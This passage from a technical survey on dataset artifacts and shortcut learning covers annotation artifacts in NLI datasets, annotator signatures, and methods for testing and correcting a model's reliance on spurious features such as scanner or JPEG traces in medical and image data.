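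Networks that had learned to use JPEG settings also became better at encoding resizing, camera make and aperture, although the experiment had not linked any of these to the class. They seem to have learned to respond to fine pixel-level traces in general, so checking only for a suspected artifact could miss related ones. Related artifacts may also be easier to remove together, since an added layer that Stojnić and colleagues trained to hide JPEG settings reduced sensitivity to other traces as well.

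As in the photoacoustic study, the encoded information varied with depth within the network. All the networks encoded compression in their early layers. A network trained on the original ImageNet lost much of this information in its deeper layers, but one trained with a strong correlation kept it.

The evidence on camera settings is less clear. Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned images in which Cramér's V between topic and camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. When the correlation was stronger, camera settings interfered more with recognition but were not consistently easier to predict. The sets also differed in their mix of topics, which could itself affect how well a model recognises objects.

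The same sensitivity can help detect AI-generated images. Other researchers had found that CLIP's representations are good at distinguishing these images from real photographs, and Stojnić and colleagues thought this might depend on pixel-level traces. They used the networks from the JPEG experiment to label each test image as real or generated according to its nearest neighbour. Networks trained with strong JPEG correlations detected generated images better than the one trained on the original data. An encoder that ignores such traces may therefore be more reliable for recognising objects but less useful for detecting generated images.

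## Finding signatures of human annotators in text datasets

People who write or label examples can leave signatures too. The best-studied case is natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The label is "entailment" if it follows, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. To build the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), researchers showed paid online workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. MultiNLI later used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other genres. The workers knew the label before they wrote each hypothesis, so any habit in how they wrote contradictions became a clue to the label.

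### The partial-input test

One way to look for clues left by annotators is to train a classifier on the hypotheses alone. If the label depends on how the premise and hypothesis relate, this classifier should do little better than always giving the most common label.

Two teams ran this test. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used a simple classifier that looks at words and word pairs. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it was right on 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35%. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a neural network, which got 69.0% on SNLI and did better than guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

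To find the telltale words, Poliak and colleagues computed how often each label accompanies a word:

$$p(\text{label} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{word}, \text{label})}{\text{count}(\text{word})}.$$

| Label | Telltale words in SNLI, with $p(\text{label} \mid \text{word})$ | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "instrument" 0.90, "least" 0.90, "Humans" 0.88 | Replace a detail with something vaguer |
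| Neutral | "tall" 0.93, "birthday" 0.85, "because" 0.83 | Add a plausible detail or reason |
| Contradiction | "Nobody" 1.00, "sleeping" 0.88, "cat" 0.84 | Deny the scene, or put the person to sleep |

Cats probably appear because so many captions described dogs. Gururangan and colleagues found that length was also a clue. The median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer.

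The annotators' instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their worked example paired a premise about two dogs running through a field with an entailed hypothesis about "animals outdoors" and a neutral one about puppies running "to catch a stick." In the resulting dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" were two of the strongest signs of entailment, and purpose clauses were a sign of neutral.

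A high score can come from sources other than annotators' habits. Poliak and colleagues' model scored 86.6% on a dataset about the roles that people and things play in events, where always choosing the most common label scores 65.4%. Some of its correct answers could come from facts about the world, such as that experts are sentient and a campaign is not. In another dataset, automatic word replacement had produced ungrammatical sentences, most of them labeled "not entailed". Someone therefore has to examine the cues to determine whether they come from annotators.

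A hypothesis-only classifier's high score shows that a cue exists, but not that a model given both sentences uses it, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out. Gururangan and colleagues found suggestive evidence that models do use such cues. The best of three strong models of the time scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. But the remaining examples could also be harder for other reasons.

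A low score from a model that sees only part of each input doesn't prove that a dataset is free of artifacts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a dataset with one code word planted in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Each of the nine pairings corresponds to a label, with three pairings per label, but neither word identifies the label on its own. A model can use this artifact to reach perfect accuracy only if it sees both sentences.

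### What later datasets did

Deleting the easy examples is not enough. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, where it becomes a new artifact. They suggest balancing cues across labels or changing how people write the examples.

For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), workers wrote hypotheses intended to make a model predict the wrong label. They saw its predictions and kept trying until it was wrong or they ran out of attempts. Other people checked the examples it got wrong. Writing against a model in this way makes the cues it already relies on less useful to the writer. *WANLI* (2022) used a language model to generate examples, which workers then revised and evaluated.

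Having language models write all the examples can make annotation artifacts worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored 86% to 96% on the hypotheses these models wrote, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. "Swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions. The artifacts also resembled those in human writing, since a classifier trained on human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, a result that *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) also reports. These models are old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

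*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, still uses the test. It reports hypothesis-only F1 scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. F1 combines how many examples of a class a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. If the scores are averages over three equally common classes, a model that always answers "neutral" would get only 16.7%, despite being right a third of the time. The low scores could therefore partly reflect models giving the same answer whenever the premise is missing. A classifier trained on the dataset's own hypotheses is a stronger check, because it can learn their cues.

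### Habits of individual writers

The hypothesis-only test mainly finds habits that many writers share. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) looks for habits that distinguish one writer from another by fine-tuning the language model BERT on MultiNLI and on two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (science) and CommonsenseQA. The five most prolific writers wrote 22% of MultiNLI, but about 53% of OpenBookQA and 70% of CommonsenseQA.

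In the first experiment, adding the writer's ID to each example raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI, although the CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance ($p = 0.12$). MultiNLI's writers produced a hypothesis for every label, so an ID alone does little to predict the label. It presumably helps because the same wording can indicate different labels depending on who wrote it.

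Models do not normally receive the annotator's ID, so the second experiment tested whether it could be predicted from the text. BERT classified each example as the work of one of the five most prolific writers or "other". F1 was 0.76 to 0.91 for the top writers of CommonsenseQA and 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for the writers of MultiNLI.

The third experiment tested the model on writers absent from its training data. For each dataset, Geva and colleagues held out five different groups of five less prolific writers and compared accuracy with that on random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, ranging from a loss of 9.5 points to a gain of 6.5 on CommonsenseQA and from a loss of 4.6 to a gain of 2.5 on MultiNLI. Some of these test sets were very small. The 23-point drop on OpenBookQA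 comes from about 44 questions, so its exact size means little, but accuracy on that dataset fell for all five groups.

#### Separating habits from difficulty

Accuracy could drop on new writers because the model hasn't seen their habits or because their questions are harder. To tell these explanations apart, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that writer's examples into the training set, removing other examples to keep its size constant. Accuracy should rise if the model lacked exposure to the writer's habits, but change little if the questions are just hard.

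On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, on questions from each of the top five writers. Some of these writers' questions had been easier than average to begin with, so comparing results with a random split can hide a writer's signature. The control cannot separate a writer's phrasing from their favourite subjects, since training on more of their examples would help in either case.

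Adding the examples barely changed accuracy on MultiNLI, which suggests that differences between its writers came mostly from how difficult their examples were. Geva and colleagues think the dataset's size and more even distribution of writers may explain this. Without their most prolific writers, MultiNLI still had about 364,000 examples from 379 people, while OpenBookQA had about 4,100 from 83.

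The hypothesis-only test shows that MultiNLI still has artifacts. If most writers use "never" for contradictions, the cue will appear in both the training and test sets no matter how the writers are divided between them. Splitting the data by writer therefore detects only the habits that writers don't share.

### A procedure for collecting and splitting text

1. Store an anonymous ID for the person who wrote each example and for everyone who labelled it, along with the version of the instructions they saw.
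2. Cap the share that any one person can contribute. These experiments don't establish a safe limit, but the two datasets with clear individual signatures got more than half their examples from five people.
3. Put all of a person's examples in either the training set or the test set, as Geva and colleagues recommend. Repeat this with several groups of people, because results for small groups vary widely, and compare each with a random split of the same size.
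4. If accuracy falls for new people, move a tenth of their examples into training, keep the training set the same size, and see whether accuracy on the rest recovers.
5. Train a classifier on part of the input to look for habits that everyone shares.

When several people label the same text, splitting the data by annotator can put that text in both the training and test sets. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) allows this overlap in its author split to test how well a model predicts new people's judgments. If a model also has to handle new texts, neither the annotators nor the texts in the test set should appear in the training set.

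### When disagreement is information

Geva and colleagues studied annotators who wrote the examples, but when annotators only label existing texts, the differences between them may be worth learning. Whether a joke is offensive can depend on who hears it, and a majority vote discards the minority's answer. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, describes a shift from treating disagreement as noise to predicting it. Many of the newer models estimate $P(y \mid x, a)$, the probability that annotator $a$ would give text $x$ the label $y$, instead of a single $P(y \mid x)$ for everyone.

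In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) learned a vector for each annotator and another summarising that person's past labels. Accuracy improved on six of eight datasets, by 4% to 17% on four of those with more than 50 annotators. The approach is much like Geva and colleagues' first experiment, but Deng and colleagues saw the gain from annotator identity as a better model of people's views, while Geva and colleagues saw it as a warning.

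Majority voting can create artifacts. If lenient raters outnumber strict ones on one post and strict raters outnumber lenient ones on the next, two similar posts can get opposite labels even though every rater was consistent. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues found in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (2024) that language models given labelled examples of emotions or moral judgments often matched individual annotators better than the majority label. The evidence is correlational, and they conclude that other factors also contribute to the models' poor performance on these tasks.

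Models that account for differences between annotators still need to be tested on new annotators. Deng and colleagues used the same people for training and testing. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested models both on annotators seen in training and on new ones, using five tasks, including rating offensiveness and politeness, and 2,614 annotators. Adding an annotator ID helped a fine-tuned language model predict how known annotators would rate new texts. For new annotators, neither IDs nor age, gender, race and education gave a meaningful improvement. Demographic details had helped with known annotators mainly when the combination identified one person, so the models had learned about individuals and little about the groups they belonged to.

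### Deciding which case applies

Writing habits are a nuisance on either view, because a worker who often writes about sleeping people is not expressing an opinion about whether one sentence follows from another. Whether differences in labels are a nuisance depends on what annotators are asked. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, would treat disagreement over how often a name appears in a document as error. They would keep disagreement over whether a remark is sexist, since people have to draw on their own beliefs to answer. Disagreement over ambiguous pictures falls in between.

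They recommend a small pilot study to see whether clearer instructions resolve the disagreement. But strict rules can make annotators agree on a poor answer. They cite a study of television violence whose detailed scheme achieved high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Asking people to review their own labels gives more direct evidence. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed 500 NLI examples that four annotators had labelled and explained. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. Chew and colleagues modelled whether judge $k$ accepts annotator $i$'s label for example $j$:

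$$\text{logit}\, P(\text{accept}) = \alpha + a_i + b_k + c_j + d_{ik}.$$

Here $a_i$ measures how acceptable annotator $i$'s labels are in general, $b_k$ how lenient judge $k$ is, $c_j$ how easy example $j$ is to agree on, and $d_{ik}$ whether judge $k$ is especially likely to accept annotator $i$'s reasoning. If $c_j$ varies far more than the other terms, people seem to be aiming at the same answer and struggling with the same examples. Large variation in the other terms, especially $d_{ik}$, suggests stable differences in interpretation.

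The variances were 0.02 for annotators, 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for examples and 0.23 for pairs. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual interpretations describe this task better than a single truth. This is plausible but uncertain, because the judge variance may reflect only how strict each judge was, and the pair variance is about a tenth of the total. All of these estimates are rough because there were only four annotators.

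Even a large pair term would not prove that people hold different but valid views. Chew and colleagues note that two annotators may agree because they share a shortcut, such as relying on how many words the sentences have in common. Annotators' explanations can help reveal such shortcuts. Having annotators label some items twice also helps, since Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators contradict their own earlier answers about 25% of the time.

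Chew and colleagues advise making items and instructions clearer if the evidence suggests there is one shared answer. If it suggests stable differences in interpretation, they advise keeping every person's label and testing whether the model predicts the spread of answers.

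## Testing whether a model relies on an artifact

Finding an artifact in the data does not show that a model relies on it, and neither does finding it in the model's representation. Suppose a network turns each chest X-ray into two numbers: $c$, which measures clouding of the lung, and $s$, which is $+1$ for scanner A and $-1$ for scanner B. A probe that checks the sign of $s$ identifies the scanner every time. Now put two different classifiers on top of the same representation:

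$$f_1 = \text{sign}(2c), \qquad f_2 = \text{sign}(2c + 3s).$$

Moving a patient to the other scanner never changes $f_1$, but it changes $f_2$ for everyone whose $c$ lies between $-1.5$ and $1.5$. The probe is 100% accurate in both cases because it measures only what the representation encodes. A test of reliance has to measure which of that information the classifier uses to make its prediction.

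### Probes and their controls

A simple test is to train a probe to predict the artifact from the model's representation, then evaluate it on new patients. But the probe can beat chance without detecting the artifact if the artifact is correlated with the diagnosis. In two large hospitals studied by Zech and colleagues, 34.2% and 1.2% of scans showed pneumonia. With equal numbers of scans from each, a probe given only the correct diagnosis could identify the hospital 66.5% of the time by assigning every patient with pneumonia to the first hospital and everyone else to the second. Training and testing the probe on patients with the same diagnosis removes this effect.

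Memorisation is another problem. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags, which it could learn only by memorising which word had which tag. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

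$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

On representations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

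*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe looked the least selective because it scored 74.48% on random tags, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The control assumes that accuracy on random tags comes only from the probe, but a representation that identifies each word also makes the tags easy to learn.

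*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that is better suited to artifacts. Its probes predict which hidden states from a language model's reasoning succeed when patched in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control probe therefore trains on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes outperform it, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another. The equivalent for scanners is to shuffle the scanner labels among patients with the same diagnosis. The control probe can still exploit the link between diagnosis and scanner, so any advantage the real probe has over it must come from something else in the representation.

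Even a well-controlled probe cannot distinguish $f_1$ from $f_2$. If a linear probe fails to detect an artifact, that does not show that the model ignores it, because the network may encode the artifact in a form that the probe cannot detect.

### Accuracy by group

If the test set has artifact labels, it is easy to compute accuracy separately for each combination of class and artifact. Splitting by artifact alone can hide a model's reliance on it. Suppose half the patients on each scanner are sick, and a model classifies everyone on scanner A as sick and everyone on scanner B as healthy. It is 50% accurate on both scanners. Only splitting by both scanner and diagnosis shows that it is 100% accurate in two groups and 0% accurate in the other two.

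The groups that matter most are often very small. If a model gets 16 of 20 patients right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 56% to 94%.

Gaps between groups can have other causes. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) mentions diseases that look different in different patients, groups with too few examples, and labels or images of uneven quality. More examples or better labels might help in those cases, but removing the artifact would not.

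### Test sets with a different correlation

Researchers can measure how much damage a shortcut could do by building test sets in which the artifact is uninformative or points to the wrong label, as in the photoacoustic correlation sweep. They should keep the share of each label fixed and change only how the artifact is divided between the labels.

If the new test set is just a resampling of the old one, the group accuracies determine the result, as they did there: overall accuracy is their average, weighted by group size. Take a model that is 95% accurate where the scanner agrees with the label and 60% accurate where it disagrees. Its overall accuracy is 91.5% if they agree in 90% of cases, 77.5% if they agree in half, and 63.5% if they agree in only 10%. (AUROC cannot be averaged in this way, because it compares patients across groups.)

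Testing on newly collected data can reveal more, because correlations that nobody labelled may also fail to hold at a new hospital. But the patients and labelling standards differ there too, so a drop in accuracy does not identify the cause. Resampling also fails when the training and test data contain no counterexamples, such as when every sick patient was scanned on the same machine.

### Masking the relevant region

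Masking involves covering the region where the real evidence should be and checking whether the model can still predict the label. It requires knowing where that region is, but it doesn't require artifact labels.

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks rely on artifacts, using 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish dataset. They trained networks on full images, images without the lungs and images with only the lungs. In two more versions, they removed or kept a whole rectangle around the lungs, because a lung-shaped hole still reveals the lung's shape.

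Networks trained and tested with the same masking did well even on images without the lungs. AUROCs for effusion (fluid around the lung) ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. The lowest AUROC with the whole rectangle removed was 0.74, for pneumonia. Logistic regression on birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the pixels outside the lungs carried more information than those three variables.

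As with the hypothesis-only test, a high score here does not show that a model given the whole input uses those clues. To check, Sourget and colleagues tested the networks trained on full images with parts of each image masked. For all five conditions, these networks scored higher with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. Some of their scores with only the lungs visible were close to chance, but this may be because an image that is black outside the lungs looks unlike anything in their training data. Their success with the lungs hidden is stronger evidence that they use clues outside the lungs.

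Some real evidence lies outside the mask, such as the heart for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and possibly some of the fluid in an effusion. A radiology resident therefore read a sample of the masked images and identified only 2 of the 35 conditions present in images without the lungs, one of them a cardiomegaly with the heart still visible. The networks were apparently using mostly features that a doctor would not recognise.

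The clues also transferred poorly to a US dataset. Networks trained on images without the rectangle around the lungs scored between 0.52 and 0.58 on it, while networks trained on full images scored between 0.56 and 0.72.

#### A shortcut inside the relevant region

The same test seemed to show that a glaucoma classifier did not rely on an artifact. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the size of the central cup relative to the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. On 1,345 eye photographs, networks scored 0.68 with full images and 0.78 with only the disc. They scored 0.58 with the disc removed and 0.44 with a rectangle around it removed, as one would expect if they relied on the disc.

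Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the visible region slightly in the glaucoma images but not in the healthy ones. The AUROC of the network trained on discs alone rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried. The network was responding to the size of the disc, which does not indicate glaucoma by itself. The full-image network may rely on size less, because this test used networks trained on masked images, where the edge of the mask makes size unusually easy to measure. Still, masking cannot detect a shortcut inside the region assumed to be legitimate.

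### Changing only the artifact

The most direct test is to edit the artifact and leave everything else alone. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn it into a score. Take inputs without the artifact that the model does not assign to class $j$, add the artifact that goes with class $j$, and count how often the prediction switches to $j$:

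$$\text{score}_j = P\big(f(x_{\text{with artifact}}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

They treat a model as reliant above 0.85 and as clean if it stays below 0.1 for every artifact and class tested.

To test whether a model relies on a visible mark, it is enough to paste the mark into some images, remove it from others, and see whether the predictions change. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied an image classifier trained on photographs in which about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in the corner. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse", and removing it from horse pictures greatly weakened the "horse" prediction. Removing the tag barely affected the predictions of a neural network fine-tuned on the same dataset.

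#### Editing with a generative model

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model raises its prediction for one disease because another is present. Nobody can paste a new disease onto an X-ray by hand, so the team used an image generator that edits a real scan according to a text prompt. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited scans realistic. For six findings, the requested change appeared in 89% to 99% of edits. The team dropped emphysema and lung nodules, which appeared in only 76% and 70% of edits.

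They then added one finding at a time to normal scans and tested four published models. Adding a single finding shifted the predictions for all the others. In ElixrB, a foundation model, predictions of pneumonia and oedema (fluid in the lungs) rose by 58 to 75 percentiles. Ark+, another foundation model, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentiles.

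Some of these increases may have been correct. Cardiomegaly appeared in 92% of the scans edited to show oedema and in 35% to 50% of those edited to show something else, so a model that predicted it was often right. A change in the hernia prediction is harder to justify when the edit added oedema. Cooke and colleagues also warn that an edit can leave changes that human readers can't see. Running the scans through the editor without adding a finding would show how much of the shift comes from the editing. Cooke and colleagues then used the edits in training, which reduced the effect.

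### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Age is harder to test than a source tag because it can be a legitimate clue to disease. Brown and colleagues therefore count age as a shortcut only when relying on it makes the model's errors more uneven across ages without making the model considerably more accurate. Their test, called ShorT, has five steps:

1. Train a network to predict both the disease and the patient's age from a shared representation.
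2. Multiply the training signal from the age task by a chosen factor. A positive factor strengthens the encoding of age, a negative one weakens it, and zero gives ordinary training.
3. Train a linear probe to predict age. Its average error in years measures the encoding.
4. Measure how steeply the model's detection rate and false-alarm rate change with age.
5. Repeat for 25 factors with five random seeds each, then check whether stronger encoding goes with larger gaps across the 125 models.

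For effusion, a probe on the ordinary network predicted age with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the mean and 6.4 for a network trained only to predict age. The team also made a biased training set, in which patients with effusion were on average 11.2 years older than those without it, and a balanced one. They applied the method to race in a model for cardiomegaly and to age in a skin-disease model. In the correlations here, positive values mean that stronger encoding went with larger gaps:

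| Prediction | Attribute | Rank correlation | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased data | Age | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | Age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Cardiomegaly | Race | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The effusion models give the clearest evidence that a model can encode an attribute without relying on it much. Probes predicted age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years for some models trained on balanced data and some trained on biased data, so the probe could not distinguish the two groups. Performance in these models changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on biased data.

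Brown and colleagues present acne as a case of unequal performance without a shortcut. The model encoded age strongly, and acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. But the correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 they count as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, so I would call the acne result inconclusive.

The correlation shows whether gaps vary with encoding, but it doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does. The test is also unreliable if the factors don't produce a wide range of encoding or if some age groups are small. Reducing a model's age information can damage other features too, and the effusion models with less age information were somewhat less accurate.

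Cooke and colleagues object that such tests do not measure how much a shortcut affects performance or show how to remove it. The race experiment partly answers the second objection, because it produced some models that were fairer than the ordinary ones and just as accurate. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) cites later findings that models with stronger demographic encoding tend to have larger performance gaps. This pattern is compatible with Brown and colleagues' results, because a tendency across models does not establish what any one model uses.

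### Looking for artifacts that nobody suspects

Most of these tests require someone to name the artifact first. Heat maps may reveal an artifact without this step. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, makes a heat map by dividing a model's output among the input pixels so that their scores add up to the output, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. But many images do not contain the artifact, and nobody can carefully inspect thousands of heat maps.

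Lapuschkin and colleagues' spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups the heat maps automatically. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, set out the procedure. Compute a heat map $h_i$ for each image, usually at reduced resolution, and measure the similarity of each pair:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

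We keep only the links between heat maps that are near neighbours, collect them in a matrix $S$, and compute $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the row sums of $S$. If the heat maps form $k$ well-separated clusters, the $k$ smallest eigenvalues of $L$ are close to zero and the next is clearly larger. The corresponding eigenvectors give each heat map $k$ coordinates, which an ordinary clustering algorithm can use to group the heat maps. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) also plots these coordinates in two dimensions so that people can inspect large datasets.

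On the horse pictures, SpRAy found four clusters: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding scenery, source tags in upright pictures, and source tags in wide ones. It also exposed an artifact that people had missed when looking through heat maps for all 20 classes. The neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed this. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied the same method to brain scans and traced a shortcut to the software step that removes the skull from the image.

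A cluster only suggests an artifact, which a person still has to recognise and test. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy performs poorly on complex features and on very small groups, which are often the ones that matter. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) searches the representation, rather than heat maps, for features shared by examples of different classes that get the same prediction. It is mainly a method for repairing models, and it does not name the features it finds.

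#### Why heat maps can miss an artifact

Adebayo and colleagues trained some models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and others to ignore all three. They then compared heat maps from four methods with an ideal map that highlights only the artifact. Their similarity score is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones.

On hand X-rays with the tag, heat maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for the clean model, which ignored it. On dog photographs, the ranges were 0.71 to 0.88 and 0.73 to 0.81 respectively, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that a model relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

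A heat map cannot highlight an artifact that is absent from the images under inspection. Even on such images, though, the maps from the model that relied on the artifact differed from the clean model's, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues from differences of this kind that some explanations may detect unknown artifacts. That comparison requires a clean model, which an auditor rarely has.

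Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. When the classifier relied on an artifact and participants had not been warned, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations lowered the rating, but not enough for people to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, only the group using concept activation rejected it, with a median of 2. Concept activation measures how sensitive a model is to a concept the user supplies, so it works only if someone already suspects the right concept.

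### When tests disagree

Cajas and colleagues ran 13 detectors on the representations of chest X-rays, using seven networks on one dataset and four on another. The detectors included probes, clustering, statistical tests and measures of group gaps. On the first dataset, 6 to 8 of the 13 detectors flagged sex and 6 or 7 flagged race.

Those counts are inflated because three of the 13 detectors flagged every artificial dataset that contained no signal. Without those three, the counts out of 10 are 3–5 for sex and 3–4 for race on the first dataset, and 2–3 for sex and 2 for race on the second.

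The detectors also found different attributes. Linear probes flagged sex in 9 of the 11 combinations of network and dataset but never flagged race, while clustering flagged race in all 11. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the networks encode race in a weaker or less linear form, in which case an audit based only on probes could miss it.

The evidence for this is weak. A fourth detector, based on frequency analysis, also falsely detected a signal every time it was tested on signal-free data with 512 dimensions, and the representations of at least one of the medical networks, RAD-DINO, have 768. Excluding that detector as well leaves clustering as the only evidence of race in RAD-DINO's representations of the second dataset.

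Cajas and colleagues eliminated false alarms on artificial data by requiring at least 7 of 12 detectors to agree, but this rule also missed the weakest signal they had planted. It is therefore worth first running each detector on signal-free data with the same number of dimensions and examples as the data being tested. Even unanimous detection would not show that a model uses the attribute, as they caution, so a positive result needs a follow-up test that intervenes on the input or the model.

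| Question | Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the representation contain the artifact? | Probe with a control matched on the label | Artifact labels | Whether the prediction uses it |
| Do errors follow the artifact? | Accuracy by label and artifact | Artifact labels and enough examples per group | Other causes of the same gap |
| How much accuracy is at risk? | Test set with a different correlation | Counterexamples or new data | Which feature caused the drop |
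| Can the model predict without the real evidence? | Masking | The location of that evidence | Shortcuts inside the region |
| Does the artifact itself change predictions? | Editing only the artifact | A realistic edit | Side effects of the edit |
| Do performance gaps follow encoding? | ShorT | Attribute labels and many training runs | The size of the harm |
| Is there an artifact nobody has named? | SpRAy | Heat maps for many images | Complex features and rare groups |

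## Rebalancing the data when the artifact is labelled

If the dataset records the artifact, the simplest remedy is to change the training data so that the artifact no longer predicts the label. Take 1,000 patients scanned on two machines:

| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 475 | 25 |
| Healthy | 25 | 475 |

The best fix is to find another 450 patients for each of the two small groups. Where that is impossible, the existing data can still be balanced in three ways, which Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, define for classes but which work equally well for groups. Subsetting keeps 25 patients from each group and discards the other 900. Upsampling draws from every group equally often, so each patient in a small group appears 19 times as often as one in a large group. Upweighting multiplies each patient's loss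 by a weight and has the same effect as upsampling on average. With four groups, the weight for a group of size $n_g$ is

$$w_g = \frac{n}{4\,n_g},$$

which is about 0.53 for the large groups and 10 for the small ones. Each group then counts as 250 patients.

These proportions match those in the earlier example, where the core feature agreed with the label 90% of the time and the artifact 95%. After reweighting, the artifact agrees with the label half the time, so its weight in the logistic regression falls from 2.94 to $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, while the core feature's weight stays at 2.20. Accuracy in the small groups rises from 0% to 90%.

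When one label or one scanner is more common than the other, making all the groups the same size also changes how common the disease is in the training data. Weighting each example by $P(y)P(z)/P(y,z)$ removes the link between label $y$ and scanner $z$ without changing how common either is.

### Why large weights are not enough

Weighting does not create new patients. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted examples would give an average as precise as the weighted one, assuming similar noise in every group:

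$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{950 \times 0.526^2 + 50 \times 10^2} \approx 190.$$

That is better than the 100 patients left after subsetting, but everything the model learns about sick patients on scanner B still comes from 25 people.

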